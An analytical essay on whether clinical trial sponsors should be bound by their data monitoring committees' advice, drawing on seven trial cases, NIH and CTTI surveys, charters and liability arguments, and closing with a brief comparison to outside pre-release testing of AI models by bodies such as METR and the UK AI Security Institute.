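| ADAPT, naproxen and celecoxib (National Institute on Aging) | Continue | Steering committee | Suspended both drugs | 7 days | Nothing at first; FDA's hold six days later blocked a quick restart |
| Argos kidney cancer trial (Argos) | Stop for futility | The company | Continued, then stopped | 14 months | Money; FDA did not object |
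| CONVINCE, verapamil (Searle, then Pharmacia) | None known | The company | Closed the trial two years early | Not known | Nothing |
| Covid-19 vaccine (AstraZeneca) | Take account of newer, less favourable data | The company | Announced the older figure, then published the newer one | 3 days between the two | A public statement by NIAID; the need for FDA's authorisation |
| Two myeloma trials, pembrolizumab (Merck) | Pause enrolment | Merck, then FDA | Merck paused; FDA ordered all patients off the drug | 21 days between the two | FDA's clinical hold |

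### Which way the decisions went

Only two of these decisions were clear overrides. ADAPT's leaders suspended treatment after advice to continue, and Argos continued after advice to stop. AstraZeneca's first announcement may have been a third override, depending on which press account of the committee's advice is right.

All three government-sponsored trials ended with participants off the drug, although no committee had clearly recommended stopping the drug. The companies' decisions varied more. Argos was more hopeful than its committee, Merck did what its committee advised, and the owner of CONVINCE stopped for reasons unrelated to the results.

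Incentives probably explain part of why the public sponsors leaned towards caution and the companies towards their products, since a company may lose a drug by stopping and an agency mostly risks criticism for harming volunteers. The public sponsors also knew more. NHLBI's staff saw the interim results in both its trials, and ADAPT's steering committee had its own people in the monitoring committee's meetings. Argos and Merck apparently learned the comparison between groups only through their committees, and CONVINCE's owner did not know it at all. The participants differed too, since healthy women taking estrogen had much less to gain from continuing than people with advanced kidney cancer. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations.

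Outsiders constrained the sponsor in only three of the seven trials. FDA did so in ADAPT and the myeloma trials, and NIAID, through publicity, in the vaccine trial. Argos ran short of money. In the other three, nobody outside the sponsor had any influence.

No sponsor in the table refused when advised to stop a trial because the treatment was harming people. Such a refusal would do the most to justify binding authority, but its absence from the table could mean either that these refusals are rare or that they stay hidden.

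The seven cases cannot show which, because they are known only through publicity. Argos had shareholders to inform, ADAPT's leaders defended themselves in a journal, and NIAID published the vaccine committee's complaint. A private company that quietly ignored its committee would not be on the list. Decisions to stop a trial are also more likely to surface, because a sponsor that stops has to explain itself to participants, whereas one that continues has nothing to announce. This may partly explain the government sponsors' apparent preference for stopping. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often sponsors override their committees.

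### How often sponsors follow the advice

The only direct count comes from the US health department's internal watchdog. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013) covers 44 large NIH-funded trials that finished in 2009 and 2010. NIH supplied records of 399 closed committee meetings from 39 of them. (The other five trials belonged to one institute, which told the inspectors that it did not receive documentation of its committees' meetings.)

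The committees made a recommendation at 365 of the 399 meetings. Seven of those recommendations were to stop the trial, four because the treatment did not work and three because the trial could not recruit enough people in time. All seven trials then ended.

The seven acceptances are reassuring, but the sample is small. If NIH had been refusing one such recommendation in five, there would still be about a 20% chance of seven acceptances in a row. None of the seven concerned harm. The inspectors also found that a fifth of recommendations were to continue with changes, such as a new consent form, but did not report whether anyone made those changes.

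NIH's acceptance of the advice may also mean less than it seems to, because staff from nine of the ten institutes attended the closed meetings where members discussed interim data. An institute that takes part can settle a disagreement before the committee puts its advice in writing, as NHLBI did when it worked with committees on advice it disliked. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not assess whether staff attendance had influenced any recommendation. Half of the 30 lead investigators who answered its survey thought institute staff should not attend closed meetings.

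The other estimate comes from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership of regulators, companies, universities and patient groups. In late 2014 it surveyed 76 committee members, 52 people who organise committees for sponsors and 15 people from the centres that prepare the statistics. The committee members reported that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations.

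That answer can tell us little, as the questionnaire published by CTTI (2021) shows. Respondents chose one option, from "always" to "never", to cover every kind of recommendation from all the committees they had known. Most recommendations are to carry on as planned, and a sponsor can accept those without changing anything. In the NIH records, a sponsor that refused every recommendation to stop would still have accepted 98% of the advice it received.

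CTTI also could not tell who was missing from its survey. It sent the survey to its own members, its project team's contacts and LinkedIn groups, let people forward it, and did not record how many saw it. Committee members who had fallen out with a sponsor may have been keener to answer, or may have quit committee work and never seen the survey.

Better numbers will be hard to get. Participants at CTTI's July 2015 expert meeting noted that little information about committees' practices is public, probably because members' duty of confidentiality outlasts the trial. According to CTTI's summary, some worried that regulators would never learn of a sponsor's refusal to act on advice. Others feared that committees allowed to contact regulators directly might do so before the sponsor had time to respond. Participants agreed that a committee should approach FDA only with the sponsor's permission,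 which does not address the first concern.

### What thirteen charters provide for

A charter could settle in advance what happens when a sponsor and its monitoring committee disagree. In the most widely used template, published in 2005 by a British research group called DAMOCLES, the monitoring committee advises the trial's steering committee. Under Queen Mary University of London's adaptation, *DAMOCLES Charter DMC* (2022), the monitoring committee should tell the steering committee's chair if the results would convince most doctors that one treatment is clearly better or worse, or if the trial plainly won't produce an answer.

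*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 real charters, which were difficult to obtain, with that template. The researchers requested charters from 18 Covid-19 trials published in leading medical journals and received four. They requested charters from nine more infectious disease trials and received one. Three charters from companies' cancer trials came from a legal database of evidence used in lawsuits. The last five were supplements to published papers, found during a separate review. Eight of the 13 charters came from publicly sponsored trials and five from commercial ones.

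All 13 charters made the committee advisory. Beyond that, they had little to say about what the sponsor must do with the advice.

| Provision | Charters (of 13) | Which trials |
|---|---|---|
| Committee is advisory | 13 | All |
| Deadline for the sponsor or trial leaders to respond | 3 | Two public, one commercial |
| Ethics committees must be told of the advice | 4 | One public, three commercial |
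| Regulators must be told | 2 | Both commercial |
| Procedure for disagreement between committee and sponsor | 2 | Both public, both British |

No charter had both a deadline for a reply and a procedure for handling disagreement, and eight had neither. In those eight trials, a sponsor that disliked its committee's advice could have delayed its response without breaking the charter. None of the five commercial charters covered a dispute with the sponsor, but three of them required someone to tell an ethics committee about the advice, compared with one of the eight public charters.

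The two disagreement clauses work very differently. One, from a trial of mosquito nets against malaria, provides for an external arbitrator. This could resolve a dispute, as NHLBI's second panel did in ALLHAT, although an arbitrator would presumably need to see the unblinded data. The charter was otherwise among the weakest. The lead investigators prepared the committee's statistical reports themselves, and the charter lacked explicit protections against members' conflicts of interest.

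The other clause, from a trial of a dengue treatment, allows the committee to stop monitoring and disband "in the unlikely event of irreconcilable differences". The threat of leaving may influence the sponsor, which would have to explain to its ethics committee why its monitors had left. But if the members did leave, participants would lose the only people watching the comparison between groups. The charter also bars members from announcing either their recommendation or the sponsor's final decision. The trial sites and the ethics committee would learn of the recommendation, but patients and other doctors would not.

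Charters vary nearly as much in how they handle disagreements within the committee, which mattered more than disputes with the sponsor in the estrogen and doxazosin trials. Under five charters, the committee was to seek consensus and vote if it couldn't reach one, and under three it was to decide by vote. One of those five also allowed the committee to bring in an outside consultant. Eckstein and colleagues report in one passage that four charters had no information on decision-making and in another that two had no guidance, so the number without guidance is uncertain.

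Some committees did not have full access to the evidence. Three charters suggested or required that members review masked data, and one of these, for a company's breast cancer trial, gave members no way to ask for anything more. Such a committee would have little basis for insisting that it knew better than the sponsor. The NIH committees for 14 of the 39 trials also reviewed only masked data at every meeting, and the inspectors did not know whether these committees had asked for more.

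Only one of the 13 charters mentioned indemnity, meaning that the sponsor would cover members' legal costs. The omission could be a serious gap for members thinking of defying a company, unless a separate contract protects them. In the CTTI survey, 63% of members and 58% of organisers said that members' contracts typically included indemnity.

Thirteen charters collected in this way cannot show what is typical. Eight came from infectious disease trials, and investigators who share a charter may be more satisfied with it than those who refuse. Three of the five commercial charters are available only because of court cases. Some trials may also have had rules about disagreement in other documents, as Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge.

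*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, leaves the final decision to the steering committee but requires it to notify the ethics committee whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, another protocol, the steering committee learns whether the monitoring committee recommends continuing but does not see the interim results, so if it rejected the recommendation, it would do so without knowing those results.

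One protocol, *YinQiSanHuang Jiedu decoction for the treatment of hepatitis B-related compensated liver cirrhosis*, appears to give the monitoring committee a share of the decision to stop the trial. The committee "makes the final decision with researchers to terminate the trial", but the protocol does not specify what happens if they disagree. The committee also checks clinical records and helps manage the drug supply, so it resembles a management team more than an independent group of advisers.

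So a sponsor can agree to treat its committee's recommendations as more than advice. When CTTI asked a focus group of FDA staff and review board members whether recommendations should be binding, the group answered that they could be more binding "if the roles are written that way". The slides that report this, CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), also record that review boards ask for a justification when a sponsor does not make a change its committee recommended. This is a useful check if the board knows about the recommendation.

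### What committee members say about pressure and disagreement

Charters describe what committees should do, while interviews give some idea of what happens in practice. Shah, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Issues Faced by Data Monitoring Committees*, interviewed 22 members who had overseen trials around the world. The members named 19 distinct duties, some mentioned by very few of them. Members who disagree about their duties are likely to disagree about when to insist on their advice. Some of those interviewed also described strong distress over ethical decisions.

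The members largely agreed that their role was advisory. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* (Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) drew on the same 22 interviews and found that members regarded the investigators, the steering committee and the sponsor as responsible for the final decision. In practice, committees may have more influence than this suggests. One statistician wanted senior people on the board because it meant "turning over a lot of really critical decision making" to them.

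Most of the 22 interviewees said that committees reach recommendations by consensus and should seldom vote. But *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, a chapter in the casebook that includes ALLHAT, states that split votes on ending a trial are very common. Both could be right, because the interviewees were describing committee work in general, most of which ends in advice to continue, while the casebook collects the hardest decisions.

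One clinician said that committee members went back to the charter when they disagreed, while a statistician reported rarely needing to. The 13 charters contain little about disagreement, so consulting them probably helps more with questions about the committee's duties than with deciding whether the evidence justifies stopping the trial.

Few members complained of pressure from sponsors. In the CTTI survey and focus groups, members said they had not felt pushed towards a particular decision, and that any pressure came from fellow members. In the inspectors' survey of NIH committees, 14 of 180 members did not believe their committee had kept its independence from NIH.

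A sponsor may also have little need to apply pressure. Most of the people Hinga and colleagues interviewed had joined committees through colleagues or collaborators, often researchers or sponsors they respected or had worked with. Honest people recruited this way may still be slow to suspect the person who invited them. The study did not compare company trials with public ones, so it cannot show whether members' experiences differ between them.

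The most detailed account of disagreement comes from trials in newborn intensive care. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* (Snowdon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews between 2009 and 2012 with 18 committee members, mostly neonatologists and statisticians. Deaths in these trials usually happen early, but doctors cannot assess severe disability until a child is about two. A committee may therefore see that a treatment is saving lives long before it can tell whether more of the survivors are severely disabled.

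Members said the main pressure in this period came from the decision itself, and they spoke of holding or losing their nerve. One neonatologist thought a committee had "just lost their nerve" when it stopped a trial after about two adverse events, although the statistics did not support stopping. Another member's committee advised for years that a trial continue, then recommended stopping it immediately. She was troubled by the thought of the babies enrolled in the meantime and would have liked to talk it over with the other members afterwards.

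Some of these disagreements had nothing to do with statistics. A statistician recalled an argument over a new treatment that was doing worse than the standard one. Some members thought it unethical to keep assigning babies to it just to find out how bad it was, while others wanted to continue until they were sure. Members also knew that parents would weigh death against disability differently, and that a committee's judgement might not match that of the families it affected. Neither more data nor a rule about which committee has the final word would settle such a disagreement, though the rule would determine whose values prevailed.

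One neonatologist in the study had seen a steering committee reject a monitoring committee's decision and had come to think this was sometimes right. She said a monitoring committee is "only a small group of people" with one set of opinions. Her point is stronger when the dispute is about values than when it is about results that only the monitoring committee has seen.

Several others mentioned steering committees that had refused advice to stop a trial. Snowdon and colleagues do not name or count the trials, and more than one member may have been describing the same case. They also do not report whether the advice concerned harm, or whether the steering committees had looked at the data before refusing. But these accounts are evidence that, outside company trials like the one Argos ran, the people running a trial sometimes continue against advice to stop without the public hearing about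 it.

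## Should a committee's recommendation bind the sponsor?

Some members of newborn-care committees recalled steering committees that had refused advice to stop a trial. If that advice had been binding, the steering committees could not have refused it, even if they were right to. The case for binding authority applies mainly to advice to stop. A binding recommendation to continue would have kept ADAPT's volunteers on celecoxib after another trial had linked the drug to heart problems, and even a committee with binding authority cannot make a company keep funding a trial it wants to abandon.

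Binding authority makes the most sense when a committee wants to stop a trial because it is harming people and the sponsor is a small company with a single product. Even then, weaker rules could prevent much of the harm with fewer drawbacks.

### Arguments for leaving the decision to the sponsor

The standard argument against binding recommendations is legal. EMA reasons that the sponsor has ultimate responsibility for the trial, so the sponsor must decide whether to follow its committee's recommendation. If the committee could overrule the sponsor, the sponsor might be held responsible for injuries it had wanted to prevent.

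That is a good reason not to let committees keep a trial going against the sponsor's wishes, but a weaker reason not to let them stop one. A sponsor that stops on its committee's orders rarely puts participants in new danger, although patients who are doing well on a drug may need a way to keep taking it. Sponsors also accept final decisions from other outsiders. In many trials, a separate committee that does not know who received which treatment decides which reported heart attacks or strokes count. *Responsibilities of Data Monitoring Committees*, by Bierer, Li and colleagues, lists that committee's decisions as final, along with those of review boards, except that an institution can refuse to host a study its board has approved. The institution can therefore be more cautious than its board but not less, and a sponsor could accept the same limit with its monitoring committee.

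A charter could record whether a committee's recommendations are binding. The University of Leicester (2026) tells its researchers to state in the charters for monitoring and steering committees whether these are advisory or executive. *Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees* (Harman, Conroy and colleagues, 2015) describes the typical British arrangement as an advisory monitoring committee and an executive steering committee, so Leicester is probably not inviting researchers to give monitoring committees binding power.

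Another argument against binding the sponsor is that it knows things its committee may not. It may have unpublished results from other trials, know that a faulty batch explains a cluster of injuries, or expect regulators to demand longer follow-up. Regulators' demands matter most when a committee wants to stop a trial because the drug works. FDA advises committees and sponsors, before stopping early, to consider whether the trial has enough data on safety, on how long the benefit lasts and on important subgroups. A committee that could order a stop for benefit might leave patients waiting for an effective drug that regulators aren't ready to license.

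Even under a binding rule, the sponsor can tell the committee what it knows. EMA considers the sponsor obliged to pass on all relevant outside information, which it can do in the open sessions of committee meetings. This does the trial little harm, whereas giving the sponsor the committee's data can spoil it. Bierer and colleagues treat a disagreement as a chance for the sponsor to clarify the data or present more, after which the committee might change its advice. A binding rule could require this exchange before the advice takes effect.

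Even if a monitoring committee could order a trial stopped, it should not be able to order changes to the trial's design. FDA wants the sponsor or steering committee to propose any change prompted by information from outside the trial, because a monitoring committee that has seen the interim results might favour changes that suit those results.

Committees can also be wrong, because early results can mislead. The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone–bupropion, an obesity drug, was safe for the heart. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, report that in roughly the first quarter of the planned data, 35 people on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, against 59 on placebo. Over the next 15 months or so the balance reversed, with 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo. The final totals were 119 and 124, for a hazard ratio of 0.95.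 LIGHT's committee advised continuing at both interim analyses. A committee that took the early results at face value might have called the drug protective and recommended stopping, and the sponsor could not have overruled a binding recommendation.

But sponsors make mistakes too, usually with less information. A charter could also limit the damage from a committee's mistakes by making a recommendation binding only if a large majority supports it, or by sending close votes to a second panel like ALLHAT's.

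Formal votes have a drawback, though. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) reports the views of an expert panel from universities, companies and government. The panel wanted committees to decide on recommendations by discussion and consensus, and criticised long, legalistic charters that impose rigid voting. If a vote could end the trial of a company's main product, the company's lawyers would want to define the quorum, the majority and the permitted grounds in advance, which would make charters even longer and more legalistic.

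### Liability and indemnity

Members with the power to end a trial might have to defend their decisions in court, and they already run some legal risk as advisers. Bierer and colleagues warn that members may be individually and jointly liable for a committee's recommendations. Participants could sue if they think the committee should have prevented their injuries, and so could investors and employees with money at stake in the result. According to Fleming and colleagues, several members had been sued or had to give sworn testimony in the preceding decade.

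It is hard to tell how large the risk is. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)*, a paper on a US research network, reports that lawsuits against members were rare and that the network's organisers knew of none that had succeeded. Ellenberg knew of cases through colleagues, but the parties had settled all of them under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders don't learn what the settlements cost. Both accounts can be true, because a settlement is not a victory in court. Even a small risk can discourage recruits. The network's organisers had trouble finding outside members because Duke, their university, generally did not cover them.

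The usual remedy for committee members' liability is indemnity from the sponsor. DeMets, Fleming and colleagues (2004), in *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members*, proposed standard wording for company contracts and noted that government trials typically had no signed agreements. Fleming and colleagues published a similar clause in 2018 that covers third-party claims unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Ordinary negligence does not remove the protection, because it is too easy to allege.

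Some participants in the 2017 panel worried that full indemnity would encourage committees to make reckless decisions. Others answered that car insurance covers negligent drivers and does not seem to make people drive much worse. Most of the panel thought that indemnified members would focus better on protecting patients.

The 2018 clause does not cover claims brought by the sponsor itself. This matters little under the present rules, because the sponsor makes the decision to end a trial and would find it hard to blame its committee. If the committee could order the trial to stop, the sponsor would become a likely plaintiff, particularly if it went bankrupt and its creditors were looking for someone to sue. A charter granting that power would therefore need a promise by the sponsor, and by anyone who takes over its claims, not to sue members for an honest decision.

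Members would also need their own lawyers. Ellenberg points out that the first duty of a company's legal staff is to defend the company, which may not serve the member's interests. She would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the premium in their fees, but insurers have too little information about the risk to price such policies easily.

Protecting committee members from liability is harder in government trials. US law prohibits federal agencies from indemnifying people who are not government employees, so NIH cannot sign the indemnity clause that companies use. Members can seek cover from their own universities or from the centre that coordinates the trial, and by 2012 several NIH institutes were arranging it through contractors. Liability is therefore a reason to arrange protection for members before giving committees more power, but probably not a decisive objection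 to doing so.

### Who would choose the members

If a committee's recommendation to stop a trial were binding, the sponsor would have more reason to appoint people who were unlikely to make one. It could do this without corrupting anyone, by choosing members who had always been patient with ambiguous safety data and avoiding anyone who had recommended stopping a similar trial.

Appointments to monitoring committees already cause concern, even though the committees only advise. Ellenberg notes that the chair of the committee for one important trial of Vioxx had substantial financial ties to Merck. Nobody can show whether those ties affected the chair's judgement, but they made people doubt that the committee had examined the heart data rigorously enough.

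Outside appointment would weaken this objection. Some people have proposed that an independent public body choose the members. Ellenberg considered that too extreme, because one organisation would struggle to find the right experts for every company trial. She suggested instead that FDA vet proposed members as it vets its own advisers, or that a central review board be able to reject those with serious conflicts of interest. FDA would need more staff to do the vetting, and a central review board could do it only for trials in which one board covers all the sites. The 2017 panel suggested a cheaper arrangement in which academic leaders of the steering committee engage the members and the data centre pays them.

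A sponsor could choose among qualified, independent experts according to how readily they raise an alarm. Vetting can remove people with financial ties, but it cannot easily detect a cautious temperament. The sponsor's power to appoint members seems a more serious objection to binding authority than its legal responsibility or special knowledge, because a better charter would not remove the problem.

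### Arguments for binding the sponsor

A sponsor may gain by continuing a trial while participants bear the risk. Argos, for example, kept raising money from investors while its trial went on. If the committee's advice had concerned deaths caused by the treatment, the same incentives would have been much more dangerous.

Other sponsors have less incentive to continue a trial against a committee's advice. Merck had a successful drug and a reputation to protect, whereas a public agency usually has nothing to sell. Continuing also costs money, and a company that ignores a warning may face lawsuits from people it injured. Companies sometimes gain by stopping a trial, as CONVINCE's owner presumably did, and giving committees a binding power to stop trials would not prevent this. These differences suggest applying a binding rule only to some trials, depending on the sponsor's position.

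Supporters of binding authority can also point out that a sponsor who rejects a warning without seeing the data is overruling better-informed people. According to Bierer and colleagues, however, it is not unusual for a small group of the sponsor's statisticians to reanalyse the data before the sponsor acts on the advice.

Such a check is useful because committees can receive faulty reports. Fleming and colleagues mention two trials in which the report reversed the treatment codes, so each group's results appeared under the other's name. Both committees noticed, but a committee that missed such an error could order a company to withdraw a drug that was saving lives. Any binding rule should leave time for someone to check the analysis, though that person could be a second independent statistician instead of an employee of the sponsor.

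A sponsor that looks at the data to judge the committee's advice can spoil the trial if the trial then continues. In the LIGHT trial, for example, the plan allowed a small team at the company to see the early results so that FDA could consider licensing the drug. More than 100 people saw them, including the board of directors. On the day the monitoring committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the data confidential, the company published the favourable early results in a filing about a patent. The steering committee then recommended ending the trial, and the company agreed. The trial closed with 64% of the planned events, and the company needed a new trial to settle whether the drug was safe.

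The problem in LIGHT was careless disclosure more than a dispute about stopping, and a careful sponsor can limit the damage from disclosure. EMA recommends that if the sponsor's representative disagrees with advice to stop, the committee and its outside experts meet in closed session with senior managers who are independent of the trial and have the power to decide, and try to reach a common decision. EMA wants them to agree because investigators who hear opposing views would be in an impossible position, and some might withdraw or become selective about which patients they enrol. This arrangement lets a few senior managers see the data without telling the people who run the trial. It is harder for a company as small as Argos, where the senior managers and the people running the trial may be the same.

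Finally, delay harms participants, as it probably did in the myeloma trials and CARET. Binding advice would remove the sponsor's share of such delays, but so would a temporary pause, and some delays happen before the committee gives any advice. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the committee reviewed results under coded group labels until there had been 33 sudden deaths on treatment and 9 on placebo. It promptly recommended stopping once it knew which group was which, but Fleming and colleagues think the coding may have delayed that recommendation. More authority over the sponsor would not have helped that committee, which needed to see uncoded results.

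### A rule for deciding

These arguments pull in different directions, but most of them affect one of four quantities. Suppose that a committee issues a number of warnings that a trial is harming people. Some are correct and some are false alarms. Let

- W be the number of correct warnings that the sponsor would override if it could,
- H be the average harm from continuing a trial that should have stopped,
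- F be the number of false alarms that the sponsor would override, and
- L be the average loss from stopping a good trial.

Binding recommendations are better than advisory ones when the harm they would prevent is greater than the loss they would cause.

In this invented example, 100 committees warn that their trials are harming people, and 80 are right. Continuing a harmful trial causes 10 serious injuries on average. Stopping a good trial harms future patients as much as 20 serious injuries would, because they wait longer for a useful drug. If the sponsors override one warning in ten without being able to tell the correct ones from the false alarms, they reject 8 correct warnings and 2 false alarms. These overrides cause 80 injuries and prevent the equivalent of 40, so the binding rule is better by the equivalent of 40 injuries.

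| Invented scenario | Harm from overriding correct warnings | Loss avoided by overriding false alarms | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors override one warning in ten, whether or not it is correct | 8 × 10 = 80 | 2 × 20 = 40 | Binding |
| Sponsors protect their products and override 16 correct warnings and 2 false alarms | 16 × 10 = 160 | 2 × 20 = 40 | Binding |
| Sponsors are good at spotting errors and override 2 correct warnings and 10 false alarms | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 | Advisory |
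| As in the first row, but the regulator promptly stops 6 of the 8 harmful trials | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 20 = 40 | Advisory |
| As in the first row, but the advice is about futility, so continuing does only a tenth as much harm | 8 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 20 = 40 | Advisory |

If a sponsor overrides correct warnings and false alarms at the same rate, that rate cancels out of the comparison. Binding advice is then better whenever the ratio of correct warnings to false alarms (80 to 20, or 4) is higher than the ratio of L to H (20 to 10, or 2). A committee that weighs L and H sensibly before it recommends stopping should meet this condition. The sponsor's freedom to override is therefore useful only if the sponsor can tell good advice from bad better than chance, or if the committee weighs L and H badly.

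The futility row treats the committee a little unfairly, since it should demand more certainty before giving advice when continuing does little harm. But the sponsor also pays for much of the waste when it wrongly continues a futile trial, so participants need less protection from its mistakes. (Statisticians' "binding" futility boundaries concern the error rate, and would not make a sponsor stop.)

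The rule assumes that committees would give the same advice whether or not it was binding, and the appointment problem suggests they might not. Suppose that under a binding rule companies chose more compliant members, who held back one warning in ten. Eight harmful trials and two good ones would then continue, the same as when sponsors overrode one warning in ten, and the gain of 40 would disappear. Outsiders would also be worse off, because a regulator or court would have no rejected warning on file to find later.

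Nobody has measured these quantities in real trials, so the rule can show which facts matter but not which answer is right for trials in general. The fourth row is the most useful for policy because it suggests that a regulator who learns of refused warnings and acts quickly may do more good than a binding rule.

### Five intermediate designs

Under one option, a committee that found the evidence of harm convincing could require the sponsor to stop the trial, and the sponsor would make all other decisions. Guidance from FDA, EMA and CTTI does not propose this, and none of the 13 charters provides for it. This authority would resemble a review board's power to withdraw approval, except that the committee would have the unblinded data.

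Such a rule would need to define harm, which can be difficult. ALLHAT, for example, never settled whether doxazosin caused heart failure or only failed to prevent it. In a case like that, a sponsor could argue that its drug was merely less effective, so the veto did not apply. The charter could avoid this by defining harm as participants being worse off in one group than in another, whatever the reason. The veto would then also cover some trials in which the new drug is safe but inferior to standard treatment, which seems right when the condition is serious.

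One option is for a recommendation to stop for harm to suspend enrolment immediately until the sponsor replies. The sponsor would then have a reason to reply quickly, because a slow reply would delay the trial. Neither EMA nor FDA makes a pause automatic, but EMA accepts that a trial may put recruitment on hold while the committee and outside experts discuss whether to recommend stopping, and FDA lists a temporary suspension of enrolment or treatment among the things a committee can recommend.

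Pausing enrolment does fairly little harm, but pausing treatment can hurt patients who are benefiting, so the committee should have to ask for a treatment pause specifically. Investigators will also take any pause as a sign that something may be wrong. Some will guess the results, and participants may leave, as they did in ADAPT. A pause of more than a few weeks may end the trial however the sponsor responds.

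One option is to require the sponsor to reply to a recommendation by a deadline and give written reasons. EMA already asks sponsors to justify and document any refusal. A deadline would fill a gap in the US rules, which do not limit how long a sponsor may take to decide whether its drug is too risky. Eckstein and colleagues found a deadline in three charters, from trials of Ebola treatments, a steroid for Covid-19 and a kidney cancer drug. NHLBI took 18 days to consult a second panel on doxazosin and decide, so three weeks should normally be enough. If deaths are accumulating quickly, the committee could set a shorter limit.

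EMA, CTTI and FDA all recommend some form of notice to regulators, but none makes it compulsory. EMA strongly advises sponsors to tell the regulator and ethics committees if they do not follow advice to stop a trial, whatever the grounds, or to change it substantially. CTTI's recommendations on monitoring committees (2025) go a little further. If the sponsor and committee cannot agree, the sponsor makes the final decision but should send regulators and review boards that decision, its reasons and the committee's written advice. Regulators and review boards may then act independently. FDA recommends only that sponsors report advice related to safety.

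CTTI asks for notice "within an appropriate time period", which is too vague for a trial that may be killing people. A mandatory rule should set a deadline in days and require the sponsor to send the data along with the committee's advice. It should also let the committee send both directly if the sponsor misses the deadline.

The charter of the mosquito net trial provides for an outside arbitrator. In 2018, Fleming and colleagues proposed a mediator for disputes about what a sponsor tells the public or leaves out, but not for disputes about stopping a trial. The mediator would hear both sides in confidence and give an opinion on what the sponsor should publish. They suggested that an industry association, a scientific academy or a professional society could choose mediators and run the process. Sponsors might agree to mediation to protect their reputation for good science.

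An arbitrator in a dispute about stopping would need the unblinded data, expertise in the disease and a few free days at short notice. The arbitrator, like a second panel, should therefore be chosen before the trial starts. Binding arbitration also takes away part of the sponsor's authority, although a company may find a neutral outsider easier to accept than its own committee.

### What each design would have changed

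The table applies the five designs to the seven main cases. "No" means that the design would probably have made no practical difference.

| Case | Binding stop for harm | Automatic pause | Deadline and reasons | Notice to regulator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen | No; the committee split | Only if a split triggered it and it covered treatment | Would have put NIH's reasons for choosing a side on record | No | No; NIH consulted a second committee |
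| Doxazosin | No; the committee split | Only if a split triggered it and it covered treatment | No | No | No; the second panel did a similar job |
| ADAPT | No; the advice was to continue | No | Clearer reasons for suspending naproxen | No; FDA had the data within days | Perhaps a ruling on restarting naproxen |
| Argos | No; the advice was about futility | No; enrolment had finished | No; the company published its reasons | No; FDA knew and did not object | Probably an earlier end, if the ruling was binding |
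| CONVINCE | No | No | No | No | No |
| AstraZeneca | No; nobody wanted to stop | No | Perhaps, if it covered advice on announcements | No | Perhaps a private settlement before the announcement |
| Pembrolizumab | No; Merck accepted the advice | Only if it covered treatment | No | Perhaps an FDA order some days sooner | No |

A binding power to stop a trial for harm would not have changed any of the seven outcomes, so these cases do not support binding authority. Such a power could still matter in a trial where the sponsor rejected a clear warning about harm and kept the rejection private.

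The estrogen and doxazosin trials would have gone differently only if a divided vote had triggered a pause in treatment. By the earlier estimates, a pause might have prevented about one stroke in the estrogen trial and four or five cases of heart failure in the doxazosin trial (ALLHAT). But under such a rule, any split committee would interrupt treatment for everyone in its trial. A pause might have made the estrogen trial hard to continue even if NIH had decided to continue it.

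In the table, the arbitrator looks most useful. It might have made a difference in three cases, though each effect is uncertain. An arbitrator would probably have agreed with Argos's committee, which would have spared some patients further injections but also ended their follow-up sooner. In the AstraZeneca dispute, the arbitrator would have had to decide between Sunday, when officials saw the results, and the announcement on Monday, and a company in a hurry might not have waited.

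For most drug trials, the best arrangement is probably to pause enrolment automatically when the committee advises stopping for harm, require the sponsor to reply in writing within about three weeks, and notify the regulator and share the committee's data with it. The sponsor would keep the final decision, but delaying would prolong the pause, and the regulator would know if it refused. This lowers the harm from wrongly overriding the committee without forcing the sponsor to accept every false alarm.

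The combination depends on a regulator that can act quickly. A trial of a surgical technique, a type of counselling or a mosquito net may involve no drug for a regulator to put on hold, and a trial across several countries may fall under authorities with different powers and few staff. The case for making a committee's recommendation to stop for harm binding, with an arbitrator to hear appeals, is stronger in such trials, provided that someone other than the sponsor appoints the committee and protects its members from lawsuits.

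## Who can stop the release of an AI model

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outsiders test a new model for danger, then decide for themselves whether to release it. Much like a monitoring committee, these evaluators can report a danger but cannot make the company act on it. Two of the best known are METR, an American nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A few other bodies have more authority, at least on paper. In June 2026 an order from the US government led one developer to switch off two models for more than two weeks.

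### How evaluators work with developers

Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions) and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute says it also normally runs its hacking tests without the developer's filters, to find out the most a model can do.

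Evaluators usually have days or weeks to test a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures from published reports. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in summer 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release. A monitoring committee follows a trial for years and can ask for another analysis if it is unsure, as CARET's did. An evaluator who wanted another month would have to ask the developer to postpone a launch.

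METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

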